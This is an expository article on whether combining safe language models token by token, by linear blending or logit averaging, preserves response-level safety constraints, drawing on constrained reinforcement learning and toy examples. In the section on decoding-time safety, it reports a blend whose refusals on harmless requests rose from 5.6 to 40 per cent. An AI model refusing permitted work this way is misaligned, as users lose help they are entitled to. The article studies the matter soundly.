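# Whether blending safe language models token by token keeps whole responses safe

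## Language models as policies and safety as a property of whole responses

Given a text, a large language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a special end token. Developers can also run two models on the same text, merge their predictions, and draw each token from the result. Safety, however, is normally a property of the whole response, for instance that it contains no working recipe for a poison. If two models each produce only safe responses when writing alone, does the merged system also produce only safe responses?

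Blending safe language models token by token can produce an unsafe response. Suppose two people write labels for bottles of bleach, which gives off a toxic gas when mixed with ammonia. One always writes "Always dilute with water", and the other always writes "Never dilute with ammonia". Both labels are safe. Now they write one label together, alternating words, with each following their own label. The first person writes "Always" and "with", the second writes "dilute" and "ammonia", and the result is the unsafe label "Always dilute with ammonia".

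An attentive second writer would notice the words "Always dilute with" and change what they had planned to write next. Whether a language model would do the same has to be tested. Its record of safe responses is poor evidence either way, because it would almost never have begun a response like that.

### Generation as a sequence of decisions

The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. *From r to Q* (2024) spells it out for language models, and Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FUSIONROUTE*, use the same set-up. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens produced so far. The action is the next token. The transition involves no chance at all: the chosen token joins the end of the prefix. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each next action, so a language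 model is a policy. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, let $s_t$ be the prefix that stands just before token $y_t$. The probability of the whole response is then the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid s_1) \times \pi(y_2 \mid s_2) \times \cdots \times \pi(y_T \mid s_T)$$

Small per-token risks accumulate over a response. If each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip, a 500-token response has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one.

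*CPGD* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, describes generation as a response-level process as well as a token-level one. In the response-level process, the entire response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. Each response has the same probability under both descriptions. But safety requirements naturally apply to whole responses, while blending combines the models token by token.

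To bring in safety, Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, argue that acceptable language does more than maximise a reward: it also respects constraints. The matching formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, for which Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give a version with a finite number of steps, following Eitan Altman's 1999 treatment. Each action in each state earns a reward $r$ and incurs a cost $c$, and the task is to find the policy that solves

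$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix, $a_t$ is the token, and $d$ is the limit on expected total cost. The expectation averages over the policy's random choices, so it depends on how often the policy reaches each prefix and picks each token there (its occupancy measure). Each additional constraint has its own cost and limit. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formulate decoding this way in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, with a safety cost that can apply before the response is complete.

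An ordinary finite decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, but Efroni and colleagues stress that under constraints the best policy may have to randomise. Mixing policies is one way to do that.

### Four kinds of constraint

A sequence-level constraint is any requirement on the finished response. A policy is individually safe if it meets the constraint when it writes the whole response alone. The meaning of individual safety therefore depends heavily on the kind of constraint.

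The formula above limits expected cost, which allows rare disasters. If one response in a hundred has a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of zero, the average is 0.5, which is below a limit of 1. Averaging over prompts loosens the limit further. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to work within budgets of tokens, tool calls or steps. They point out that if a constraint pools all the budgets, a policy can overrun the tight ones and compensate on the generous ones, so they gave each budget its own constraint. Similarly, when a safety cost is averaged over all users' questions, good behaviour on cooking questions can offset harmful answers about chemistry.

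A limit on the probability of a forbidden set of responses $F$ has the form $\Pr(y \in F \mid x) \le \delta$. It restricts how often violations occur, regardless of their severity. It is a special case of an expected-cost limit. If each forbidden response incurs a cost of 1 at its end and all other responses incur no cost, the expected cost equals the probability of $F$.

Some rules must never be broken. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) encoded constraints for reinforcement-learning agents as finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence of events and flag violations. They then added the automaton's state to the agent's own. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) applies automata to text. At the last step, its decoder gives probability zero to every token that would complete a disallowed sequence,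 so every sequence it returns obeys the rule, even if the estimates that guided the earlier tokens were wrong. Ji and colleagues aim for something close to this with graded costs. Their method includes the remaining safety budget in the state and assigns an infinite cost to running out, so the limit applies to each response, not just to the average.

Finally, a constraint may require a relation between parts of a response, such as that the conclusion follow from the working or that a warning match the instruction it accompanies. This too defines a forbidden set, but it deserves separate treatment because no single token is at fault. For example, "always" and "ammonia" are each harmless on a bleach label, but an instruction to always mix the bleach with ammonia is dangerous.

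Refusal belongs mostly with the forbidden-set limits. Evaluators give a model a collection of harmful requests and report how often it declines, which estimates the probability of a complying response. But refusal also has a relational side. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) paired a mathematics model that fine-tuning had made less safe with a small aligned anchor model, a trusted model whose predictions keep a less trusted one close to safe behaviour. When the anchor was used only for the first six decoding steps, the system refused and then gave the harmful answer. Because only the anchor was safe, this case doesn't test the blending of two safe models. It does show that a response can open with a refusal and still be unsafe, so a test that searches for refusal phrases can wrongly count it as safe.

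Honesty is harder to classify because it involves both consistency, which depends on how the parts of a response relate to each other, and truth, which depends on how the response relates to the world. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that rules based on whether an output is true are undecidable, meaning that no program gets every case right. If the model can produce any string, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. No guard can therefore exactly enforce a general rule against stating falsehoods, though one can still limit and measure how often they occur.

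Narrow constraint satisfaction, such as producing text in a required format, is the easiest of the three to handle. If an automaton can check a requirement, that requirement can be an absolute rule.

### Three ways to combine two policies

Take two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A per-response mixture chooses one policy at random before the first token and lets it write everything:

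$$P_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = w\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + (1-w)\,\pi_2(y \mid x)$$

A linear blend averages the next-token probabilities at every prefix $s$ and samples from the average:

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(a \mid s) = w\,\pi_1(a \mid s) + (1-w)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)$$

The two formulas look alike, but the linear blend chooses between the models again at every token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that sampling from the averaged distribution is equivalent to picking one model at random for each token and sampling from that model alone. It is as if the two label writers tossed a coin before every word to decide who writes it.

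Logit averaging works on the scores behind the probabilities. A model first computes a real number for each token, its logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which yields probabilities. Averaging logits therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities and normalising:

$$\pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)^{w}\,\pi_2(a \mid s)^{1-w}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{b} \pi_1(b \mid s)^{w}\,\pi_2(b \mid s)^{1-w}$$

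The normalising sum $Z(s)$ is the overlap of the two distributions. It equals 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 if they share little.

A small example fixes the quantities. The prefix is "Always dilute with", only three tokens can follow, and $w = 1/2$.

| | water | ammonia | care |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Second policy | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Linear blend | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
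| Logit averaging | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Logits of 2.77, 0 and 2.08 produce the first row, and logits of 0, 2.77 and 2.08 produce the second. Their averages are 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08, whose exponentials are in the ratio 4 : 4 : 8, which gives the last row. The overlap is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.64. Logit averaging favours "care", the token to which both policies give the same probability.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, as an average log-ratio:

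$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between the two policies is 1.66. In general, KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. From the blend to either policy, it is 0.45 for logit averaging and 0.51 for the linear blend. From either policy to the blend, it is 0.39 for logit averaging and 0.32 for the linear blend, so logit averaging has the lower divergence in the first direction and the linear blend has the lower divergence in the second. This agrees with a general result in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that the normalised product (here, logit averaging) minimises the weighted KL divergence from the combination to its components, and the weighted sum (the linear blend) minimises it in the opposite direction.

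The example extends to whole labels. Suppose the first policy begins with "Always" 99 per cent of the time, the second begins with "Never" 99 per cent of the time, and both continue with "dilute with". A policy is safe if it produces "Always dilute with ammonia" with a probability of at most 5 per cent. The first policy produces that label with probability 4.0 per cent and the second with 0.6 per cent, so both are safe. The per-response mixture is also safe, at 2.3 per cent, but the linear blend, at 17 per cent, and logit averaging, at 12.5 per cent, both exceed the limit.

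The damage comes from the second row of the table. "Always dilute with" is an off-path prefix for the second policy, meaning that the policy would rarely produce it alone but must continue it inside a blend. If the second policy had the first policy's probabilities at that prefix, both blends would fall to 2 per cent.

Off-path prefixes occur in practice. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) describes a blend that began the name "Sofia" with the token "So", although one of the models represents the whole name as a single token. Continuing from a fragment it would not normally see, that model produced a corrupted character, and such errors accumulated in long answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the two models scored 72.4 and 74.8 per cent alone, but an existing method that averaged them at every token scored 59.6. The models' competence on their own prefixes did not carry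 over to the blend's prefixes, though these figures measure accuracy, not safety, and mismatched vocabularies are a special cause.

Multiplying probabilities at each token also gives different results from multiplying the probabilities of finished responses. Chan and colleagues looked for completions that GPT-2, an early language model, found probable after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Compared with the whole-response product, the token-level product put too much weight on "a great guy." and too little on "Carl Sagan.", because a bland opening such as "a" suits both prompts whatever comes later. They then scored 200 completions under a single prompt asking for a physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response product and 0.090 with the token-level product.

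### Why developers combine models while decoding

Retraining is expensive, and it fixes one tradeoff between safety and usefulness in the model's parameters. With a blend, developers can choose the weight $w$ at deployment. They can also weight policies trained for different aims in the same way, which is called multi-objective decoding.

More often, the purpose of blending is to make a less safe model safer. Chawla and colleagues combined their 3-billion-parameter anchor with five less safe models. Their formula averages probabilities, so the blend is linear, although they call it "logit mixing" in their title. They applied it to the anchor's 50 most likely tokens at the opening of the response, and a further model then picked the safest of three candidates. Average refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 38.1 to 91.5 per cent, counted by matching refusal phrases. The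 anchor's caution also carried over to harmless requests, with one model's refusals on XSTest rising from 5.6 to 40.0 per cent.

*A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method, which takes only the change that fine-tuning made to a small model's logits and adds it to a large model's logits, $z_{\text{large}} + \lambda\,(z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{small}})$. The large model itself is unchanged. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested an earlier method that uses an aligned guide model at uncertain positions, and found that some pairings did better than the unaligned model alone and others did worse. To fix this, they blend the two models linearly, with a weight that depends on how confident each model is.

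Combining models can also be more efficient. Xiong and colleagues argue for combining small specialists because several of them can be cheaper to train and run than one large generalist. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses a small safety-tuned model to draft tokens for a larger one, both to make responses more cautious and to generate them faster. A linear blend needs only one randomly chosen model per token, so Fu and colleagues could run it 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than by computing the average explicitly.

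## Picking one model per response versus averaging probabilities at every token

On the bleach label, the per-response mixture produced the dangerous instruction 2.3 per cent of the time and the linear blend 17 per cent, although both used the same two policies with equal weights. The mixture's rate is the average of the policies' own rates, 4.0 and 0.6 per cent. Because a per-response mixture always averages its policies' rates, it stays within any limit on the rate of dangerous responses that both policies meet, while a linear blend may not.

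### Why a per-response mixture keeps the limit

Let $C(y)$ be the total cost of a finished response $y$. Under a per-response mixture, the expected cost for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[C] = \sum_y \big[w\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + (1-w)\,\pi_2(y \mid x)\big]\,C(y) = w\,\mathbb{E}_{1}[C] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{2}[C]$$

If both policies are safe, each expectation on the right is at most $d$, so their weighted average is also at most $d$. A limit of $\delta$ on the probability of a forbidden set carries over too, because it is a special case of an expected-cost limit. Setting $\delta = 0$ covers rules that must never be broken.

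The proof assumes nothing about how the models work. It holds even if they disagree at every token, and whether harm is scored for each token or for the whole response. The same steps work for any number of models and for several safety limits at once. They also give the mixture's risk when one model is unsafe. If a model that breaks a rule in 10 per cent of its responses writes a fifth of all responses, and a model that never breaks it writes the rest, the mixture breaks it in 2 per cent.

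*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to any requirement that a list of expected measurements lie in a convex set, which is a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. If two models meet such a requirement, a mixture that picks one of them for each response also meets it, because the mixture's expected measurements lie on the segment between theirs.

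Some requirements are not linear in the distribution over responses. Suppose a rule requires two answers to the same question to agree at least 95 per cent of the time. A model that always answers "yes" and a model that always answers "no" both satisfy it, but an equal mixture of the two gives matching answers only half the time. This is because the rate of agreement depends on the squares of the answers' probabilities.

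The system must also use the model it draws for all the text that the safety rule covers. If a rule limits the total harm in a conversation, the system has to draw one model for the whole conversation, because drawing a new model for each message would let one model continue what the other had started.

Rewards average the same way as costs, so a mixture's expected reward never exceeds that of its better component. People often blend models to combine one model's knowledge with another's caution in a single response, and a mixture can't do this.

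### Occupancy measures

Efroni and colleagues use a version of the occupancy measure for processes with a fixed number of steps, where $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the process is in state $s$ at step $h$ and the policy then takes action $a$. The expected cost is the sum of $q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)$ over all steps, states and actions, so a limit on expected cost is a linear constraint on $q$.

For text the definition becomes simpler, because a prefix records every token that led to it and its length gives the step. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that the policy produces the tokens so far in prefix $s$. Then

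$$q(s,a) = P(s)\,\pi(a \mid s), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_b q(s,b)}$$

The formula on the right recovers the policy from its occupancy measure, at every prefix the policy can reach.

A table of numbers is an occupancy measure only if no entry is negative, the probabilities at the starting prefix add up to 1, and the probability of leaving any other state equals the probability of arriving in it. For text, the last condition means that $\sum_a q(sb,a) = q(s,b)$, where $sb$ is the prefix $s$ followed by a token $b$ that doesn't end the response.

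These conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. For discounted processes, which give later steps less weight, *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) cites a theorem from Altman's 1999 book that the feasible occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative solutions of a system of linear equations. A weighted average of two solutions is another solution, so the feasible occupancy measures form a convex set. The per-response mixture has the occupancy measure $w\,q_1 + (1-w)\,q_2$, which lies on the line between the occupancy measures of its components.

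Averaging the policies' probabilities at every token usually gives a different distribution over responses than picking one policy per response, because $P(s)$ is a product of token probabilities. A linear blend averages each factor, and a product of averages generally differs from an average of products. Suppose one policy always writes a certain two-token text, and the other gives both of its tokens probability 0. Picking one of the two policies with equal probability for each response produces the text half the time. An equal linear blend gives each token a probability of 1/2, so it produces the text only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it produces other texts, including some that neither policy would write alone.

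### The linear blend as a sum over switching patterns

Since a linear blend is equivalent to choosing one policy at random for each token, it is possible to list every sequence of choices. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_T)$ record which policy supplies each token, and let $k(z)$ be the number of tokens from $\pi_1$. Responses that end early can repeat the end token until they reach length $T$. Expanding the product of averages gives

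$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big[w\,\pi_1(y_t \mid s_t) + (1-w)\,\pi_2(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = \sum_{z} w^{k(z)}(1-w)^{T-k(z)} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{z_t}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Each pattern $z$ defines a spliced policy, which switches between the two models at fixed places. The blend's expected cost is the weighted average of the spliced policies' expected costs, so the blend meets the limit only if that average does. An absolute rule is stricter because every spliced policy must obey it, and one policy's compliance cannot offset another's violation. Logit averaging cannot be expanded this way, because it normalises its product separately at every token.

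Only two of the $2^T$ patterns have a single model writing the whole response. With equal weights, these two patterns make up half the total weight for a two-token response, 0.2 per cent for ten tokens and almost none for a hundred. For long responses, evidence that each model is safe on its own therefore covers only a tiny part of what the blend does.

A medical example shows the consequence. An instruction consists of two numbers, the tablets to take each time and the times to take them each day, and the limit is 4 tablets a day. Policy A always writes "2 tablets, 2 times" and policy B always writes "1 tablet, 4 times". Both are individually safe. Each policy also ignores the first number when it chooses the second, so A always continues with "2 times" and B with "4 times". In an equal linear blend, the four possible patterns are equally likely:

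| First number from | Second number from | Instruction | Tablets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 tablets, 2 times | 4 |
| A | B | 2 tablets, 4 times | 8 |
| B | A | 1 tablet, 2 times | 2 |
| B | B | 1 tablet, 4 times | 4 |

The blend prescribes 8 tablets, twice the limit, with probability 1/4. Its mean dose is 4.5 tablets, so it would also break a limit of 4 on the average dose. The per-response mixture always prescribes 4 tablets, because it uses only the rows in which one policy supplies both numbers.

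Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem. If A has weight $w$, the mean dose is $(1+w)(4-2w) = 4 + 2w(1-w)$, which exceeds 4 for every weight strictly between 0 and 1. With other policies, blending can lower the mean dose. If one writes "1 tablet, 1 time" and the other "2 tablets, 2 times", an equal linear blend averages 2.25 tablets, compared with 2.5 for the per-response mixture. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) states that, in general, expected return is neither convex nor concave in the policy. A developer therefore has to evaluate the spliced responses to tell whether blending will raise or lower the expected cost.

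The failure disappears if each policy adapts to the first number. If both policies write "2 times" after "2 tablets" and "4 times" after "1 tablet", all four rows of the table come to 4 tablets. Each policy's own responses stay the same, so a tester can detect the adaptation only by giving a policy a beginning it wouldn't write itself, such as "2 tablets" for policy B.

Partial adaptation reduces the risk proportionally. If B adapts to "2 tablets" with probability $r$, the equal blend prescribes 8 tablets with probability $(1-r)/4$. To keep this below 5 per cent, B must adapt more than 80 per cent of the time. More generally, the condition is that future risk under both policies stays within a bound at every prefix the blend can reach.

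A linear blend is as predictable as a per-response mixture in the special case where the two policies differ at only one step. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) call the linear blend a "step mixture" and the per-response mixture an "episodic mixture". They prove that in this case the step mixture's occupancy measure is the weighted average of the two policies' occupancy measures. In the switching expansion, only the choice at that step matters, so all $2^T$ patterns reduce to two distinct policies.

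Their algorithm, StepMix, uses this result to learn a better policy without falling below a minimum expected reward in any episode (one complete run from start to finish). It starts with a trusted baseline policy and an untested policy that might earn more reward. It then builds a series of candidates, each of which follows the baseline for a set number of steps and the untested policy after that. It calculates a pessimistic estimate of each candidate's expected reward and finds the candidate with the fewest baseline steps whose estimate still meets the minimum. It then blends that candidate with the one that has one fewer baseline step. In random test problems with five states and three steps, StepMix never violated the constraint, whereas an algorithm without the constraint did so early in training.

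StepMix blends safely because it evaluates the splices rather than inferring their safety from that of the original policies. Two language models usually differ at almost every prefix, so the one-step result rarely applies to them directly. Evaluating their splices requires generating text from mixed prefixes.

### Weights that depend on the text so far

Token-level sampling can reproduce the per-response mixture exactly if the weights change as the response grows. Let $P_1(s)$ and $P_2(s)$ be the probabilities that the two policies give to the tokens produced so far, both equal to 1 before the first token. At each prefix, the sampler multiplies each policy's initial weight by the probability that policy gave the prefix, and then normalises:

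$$\alpha(s) = \frac{w\,P_1(s)}{w\,P_1(s) + (1-w)\,P_2(s)}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \alpha(s)\,\pi_1(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha(s))\,\pi_2(a \mid s)$$

To see that this works, note that $P_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s) = P_i(sa)$, the probability of the prefix extended by $a$. Substituting gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{w\,P_1(sa) + (1-w)\,P_2(sa)}{w\,P_1(s) + (1-w)\,P_2(s)}$$

When these fractions are multiplied along a response, each numerator cancels with the next token's denominator. The first denominator is 1, so the product is the last numerator, $w\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + (1-w)\,\pi_2(y \mid x)$, which is the response's probability under the per-response mixture.

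The formula for $\alpha(s)$ is Bayes' rule. If one policy were drawn at random to write the whole response, $\alpha(s)$ would be the probability, given the text so far, that it was $\pi_1$. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures and normalizing at each state to recover a policy gives the same result.

In the tablet example, the weights start at 1/2 each. The text "2 tablets" has probability 1 under A and 0 under B, so A then has all the weight and the instruction continues "2 times". After "1 tablet", B has all the weight and the instruction continues "4 times". The total dose is always 4 tablets because the weights change with the first number, even though neither policy adapts to it.

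The change is less complete for the bleach label. The text "Always dilute with" has probability 0.99 under the first policy and 0.01 under the second, so these become the two policies' weights. The probability of "ammonia" as the next word is then $0.99 \times 0.04 + 0.01 \times 0.64 = 0.046$, compared with 0.34 in the linear blend. Half of all labels begin with "Always", so the dangerous label appears 2.3 per cent of the time, exactly as in the per-response mixture.

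This is an instance of a game theory theorem that Harold Kuhn published in 1953. A mixed strategy chooses at random among complete plans of action before the game starts, and a behaviour strategy makes a separate random choice at each decision point. Kuhn showed that every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy with the same outcome probabilities, and vice versa, if the player has perfect recall, meaning they remember all their earlier moves and information. The per-response mixture is a mixed strategy, $\pi^*$ is the matching behaviour strategy, and the prefix provides perfect recall. The linear blend with fixed weights is also a behaviour strategy, but it generally matches a different mixed strategy.

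Without full recall, the equivalence holds only in part. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that, under mild conditions, any policy that uses its history has a counterpart that looks only at the current state and has the same occupancy measure. This covers a policy drawn at the start of each episode. But they warn that whole episodes can have different probabilities under the two policies. In their example, a policy in a single-state process repeats an action a fixed number of times and then stops. If it repeats the action three times, every episode has four steps. The matching memoryless policy stops with probability 1/4 at each step, so its episodes also average four steps, but about 32 per cent are longer. It would meet a four-step limit on average length but break a rule that no episode may exceed four steps. This problem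 does not arise with text, because each prefix can be reached by only one history.

Generating text with $\pi^*$ is inefficient because it must run both models on every token to update the weights. Drawing one model at the start gives the same distribution and runs only that model. The weights also tend to shift quickly towards one model. For example, after ten tokens that are each twice as probable under $\pi_1$, the odds in favour of $\pi_1$ have grown by a factor of 1,024. The derivation shows that averaging at every token is harmless in itself. The failure comes from fixed weights, which let a policy keep its full influence on the next token even after a prefix it would almost never have generated.

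### Mixed policies in constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers face the same choice when they train a policy under constraints. A common approach penalises the policy for each unit of the quantity being limited, using a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm trains a policy to maximise reward minus this penalty, raises the weight if the policy exceeds the limit, lowers it if the policy stays below the limit, and repeats. The policies from successive rounds, called iterates, may alternate between exceeding the limit and being too cautious. For many of these algorithms, the guarantee covers only a mixture over all the iterates.

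Miryoosefi and colleagues specify that the system draws one policy from such a mixture before taking any action and uses it for the entire episode. Their algorithm, ApproPO, treats training as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the weights on the measurements. After $T$ rounds, the mixture's expected measurements are as close to the target set as possible, up to an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus the errors made in training and measuring each policy. They tested it on a small grid world where a simulated Mars rover had to reach a goal while keeping its discounted probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2. ApproPO met the constraint after about 8,000 steps of experience. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, likewise draw one iterate uniformly at random and run it for the whole episode.

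Mixtures of this kind can need very few policies. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, consider processes that end reliably under every policy, a condition that any cap on response length satisfies. They prove that a mixture of at most $d+1$ deterministic policies can match any policy's expected totals for $d$ quantities. For one reward and one safety penalty, three policies are enough. This result assumes that the deterministic policies can be chosen freely, whereas a mixture of two given language models can reach only the expected totals on the line segment between theirs.

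*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* argues that the convergence proofs in Miryoosefi et al. and Le et al. are invalid because they equate the return of an average policy with the average of the iterates' returns. The objection is sound if the mixture averages action probabilities. If policies A and B were two iterates, the averaged policy would prescribe 8 tablets a quarter of the time. But both papers describe drawing one policy per episode, and in that case the two returns are equal by definition. Miryoosefi et al. write their mixture as $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \pi_t$, which looks like an instruction to average probabilities. A programmer who implemented it that way would lose the guarantee.

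Even when the system runs the mixture correctly, the guarantee is weaker than for a mixture of two safe models, where every draw is safe, because individual iterates may not be safe. Suppose the limit is 4 and two iterates have expected costs of 0 and 8. Their equal mixture meets the limit with an expected cost of 4, but half of all episodes use a policy whose expected cost is twice the limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call reliance on such mixtures potentially dangerous for this reason.

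Efroni and colleagues draw a related distinction between two ways of counting violations during training. Suppose the limit is 4 and two iterates have costs of 3 and 5. The signed errors add up to zero because the shortfall cancels the excess, while counting only the excess gives a total of 1. Efroni and colleagues could bound the total excess for their methods based on linear programming, but only the signed total for their Lagrangian methods.

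### Guarantees for the final policy

A mixture over iterates also requires storing every policy from training, which is impractical for large neural networks. Practitioners therefore usually deploy the last iterate, although the guarantee doesn't cover it and its behaviour can oscillate between rounds. Researchers who study last-iterate convergence try to prove that the final policy comes close to the best reward and nearly meets the limits.

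The difficulty arises partly because the best policy under constraints may have to randomise, while the best policy for a fixed constraint weight can be deterministic. A small change in the weight can then make the algorithm jump from one deterministic policy to another. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Each weight then has exactly one best policy, and the algorithm can adjust the weight by ordinary gradient descent. On a two-action test problem, their method converged to the optimum with no constraint violation, while an established method kept oscillating. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification* points out that entropy bonuses can bias the solution away from the behaviour that the cost functions were meant to produce. The augmented Lagrangian method replaces the bonus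 with a penalty on the square of the constraint violation.

The newer entropy method is also faster in theory. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ evaluations of the policy gradient to bring both the loss of reward and the violation below $\varepsilon$, while the augmented Lagrangian method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is roughly 3,200 evaluations compared with a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

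For text, the proofs' assumptions may matter more than the speed of convergence. Many earlier proofs require training episodes to start in every possible state with some probability, which for a language model would mean starting from every possible prefix. The entropy method removes this requirement, but its proofs cover only policies with a separate entry for each state and action, or policies of a simple form called log-linear. According to *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), researchers also want convergence rates that don't depend on the number of states or actions. This matters for text because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ prefixes of ten tokens.

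Mixtures remain in use despite these advances. For example, the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) averages over the policies from an inner training loop. A last-iterate guarantee also doesn't make a policy safe to blend, because it limits the expected cost only when that policy acts alone from the start. The tablet policies A and B both satisfy such a limit exactly. A developer could train each with a method that has a perfect last-iterate guarantee, but the token-by-token blend would still prescribe 8 tablets to one patient in four.

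## Averaging logits and the later disagreement it ignores

A linear blend with fixed weights departs from the per-response mixture, while logit averaging only approximates the product of two policies' probabilities for whole responses. Developers have a good reason to want that product because, under common training methods, it is the best compromise between the two policies' aims. In a simple example, using logit averaging instead raises the risk of a forbidden response from about 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

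### Why multiplying policies looks optimal

To train a language model on human preferences, developers start with a reference model that has learned from example responses. They choose a reward, usually a second model that scores whole responses, and adjust the reference model until its responses score higher. Because unnatural text can also earn high scores, they penalise the model for moving away from the reference. For a prompt $x$ and a reward $r_i$, the task is

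$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution, known as the KL-regularised optimum, is

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}}{N_i(x)}$$

where $N_i(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another gains a factor of 2.7 in relative probability.

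Now take one policy trained this way for $r_1$ and another trained for $r_2$, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$. Raise the first to the power $w$ and the second to the power $1-w$, and multiply:

$$\pi_1(y \mid x)^{w}\,\pi_2(y \mid x)^{1-w} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The two powers of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ combine into one because their exponents add up to 1. Once normalised, the right-hand side is the KL-regularised optimum for the weighted reward $w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_2$. A developer with two trained policies could therefore get the best policy for any weighting without training a third.

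The result assumes equal penalties. If they differ, each reward counts in proportion to $w_i/\beta_i$, so with equal weights and penalties of 0.1 and 0.2, the first reward counts twice as much as the second. The result also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real training only approaches. The derivation multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, while logit averaging multiplies the probabilities of single tokens.

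### Decoding-time realignment and multi-objective decoding

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a reference model and one model aligned from it, to estimate how the aligned model would have behaved with a different penalty. The algebra above shows that a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ gives the product of the aligned model to the power $\lambda$ and the reference model to the power $1-\lambda$. The paper approximates this product by sampling each token from the combined logits $\lambda\,z_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{ref}}$.

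They then retrained models at several penalty strengths and compared them with the approximation. On a summarisation task, they varied $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10 and had a larger model, PaLM 2, judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The two sets of models performed similarly, even for $\lambda$ above 1, where the formula extrapolates beyond the aligned model. This tests the token-level approximation directly, but it was probably an easy test. The aligned model had been trained with a penalty for diverging from the reference model, so the two probably agreed on most tokens.

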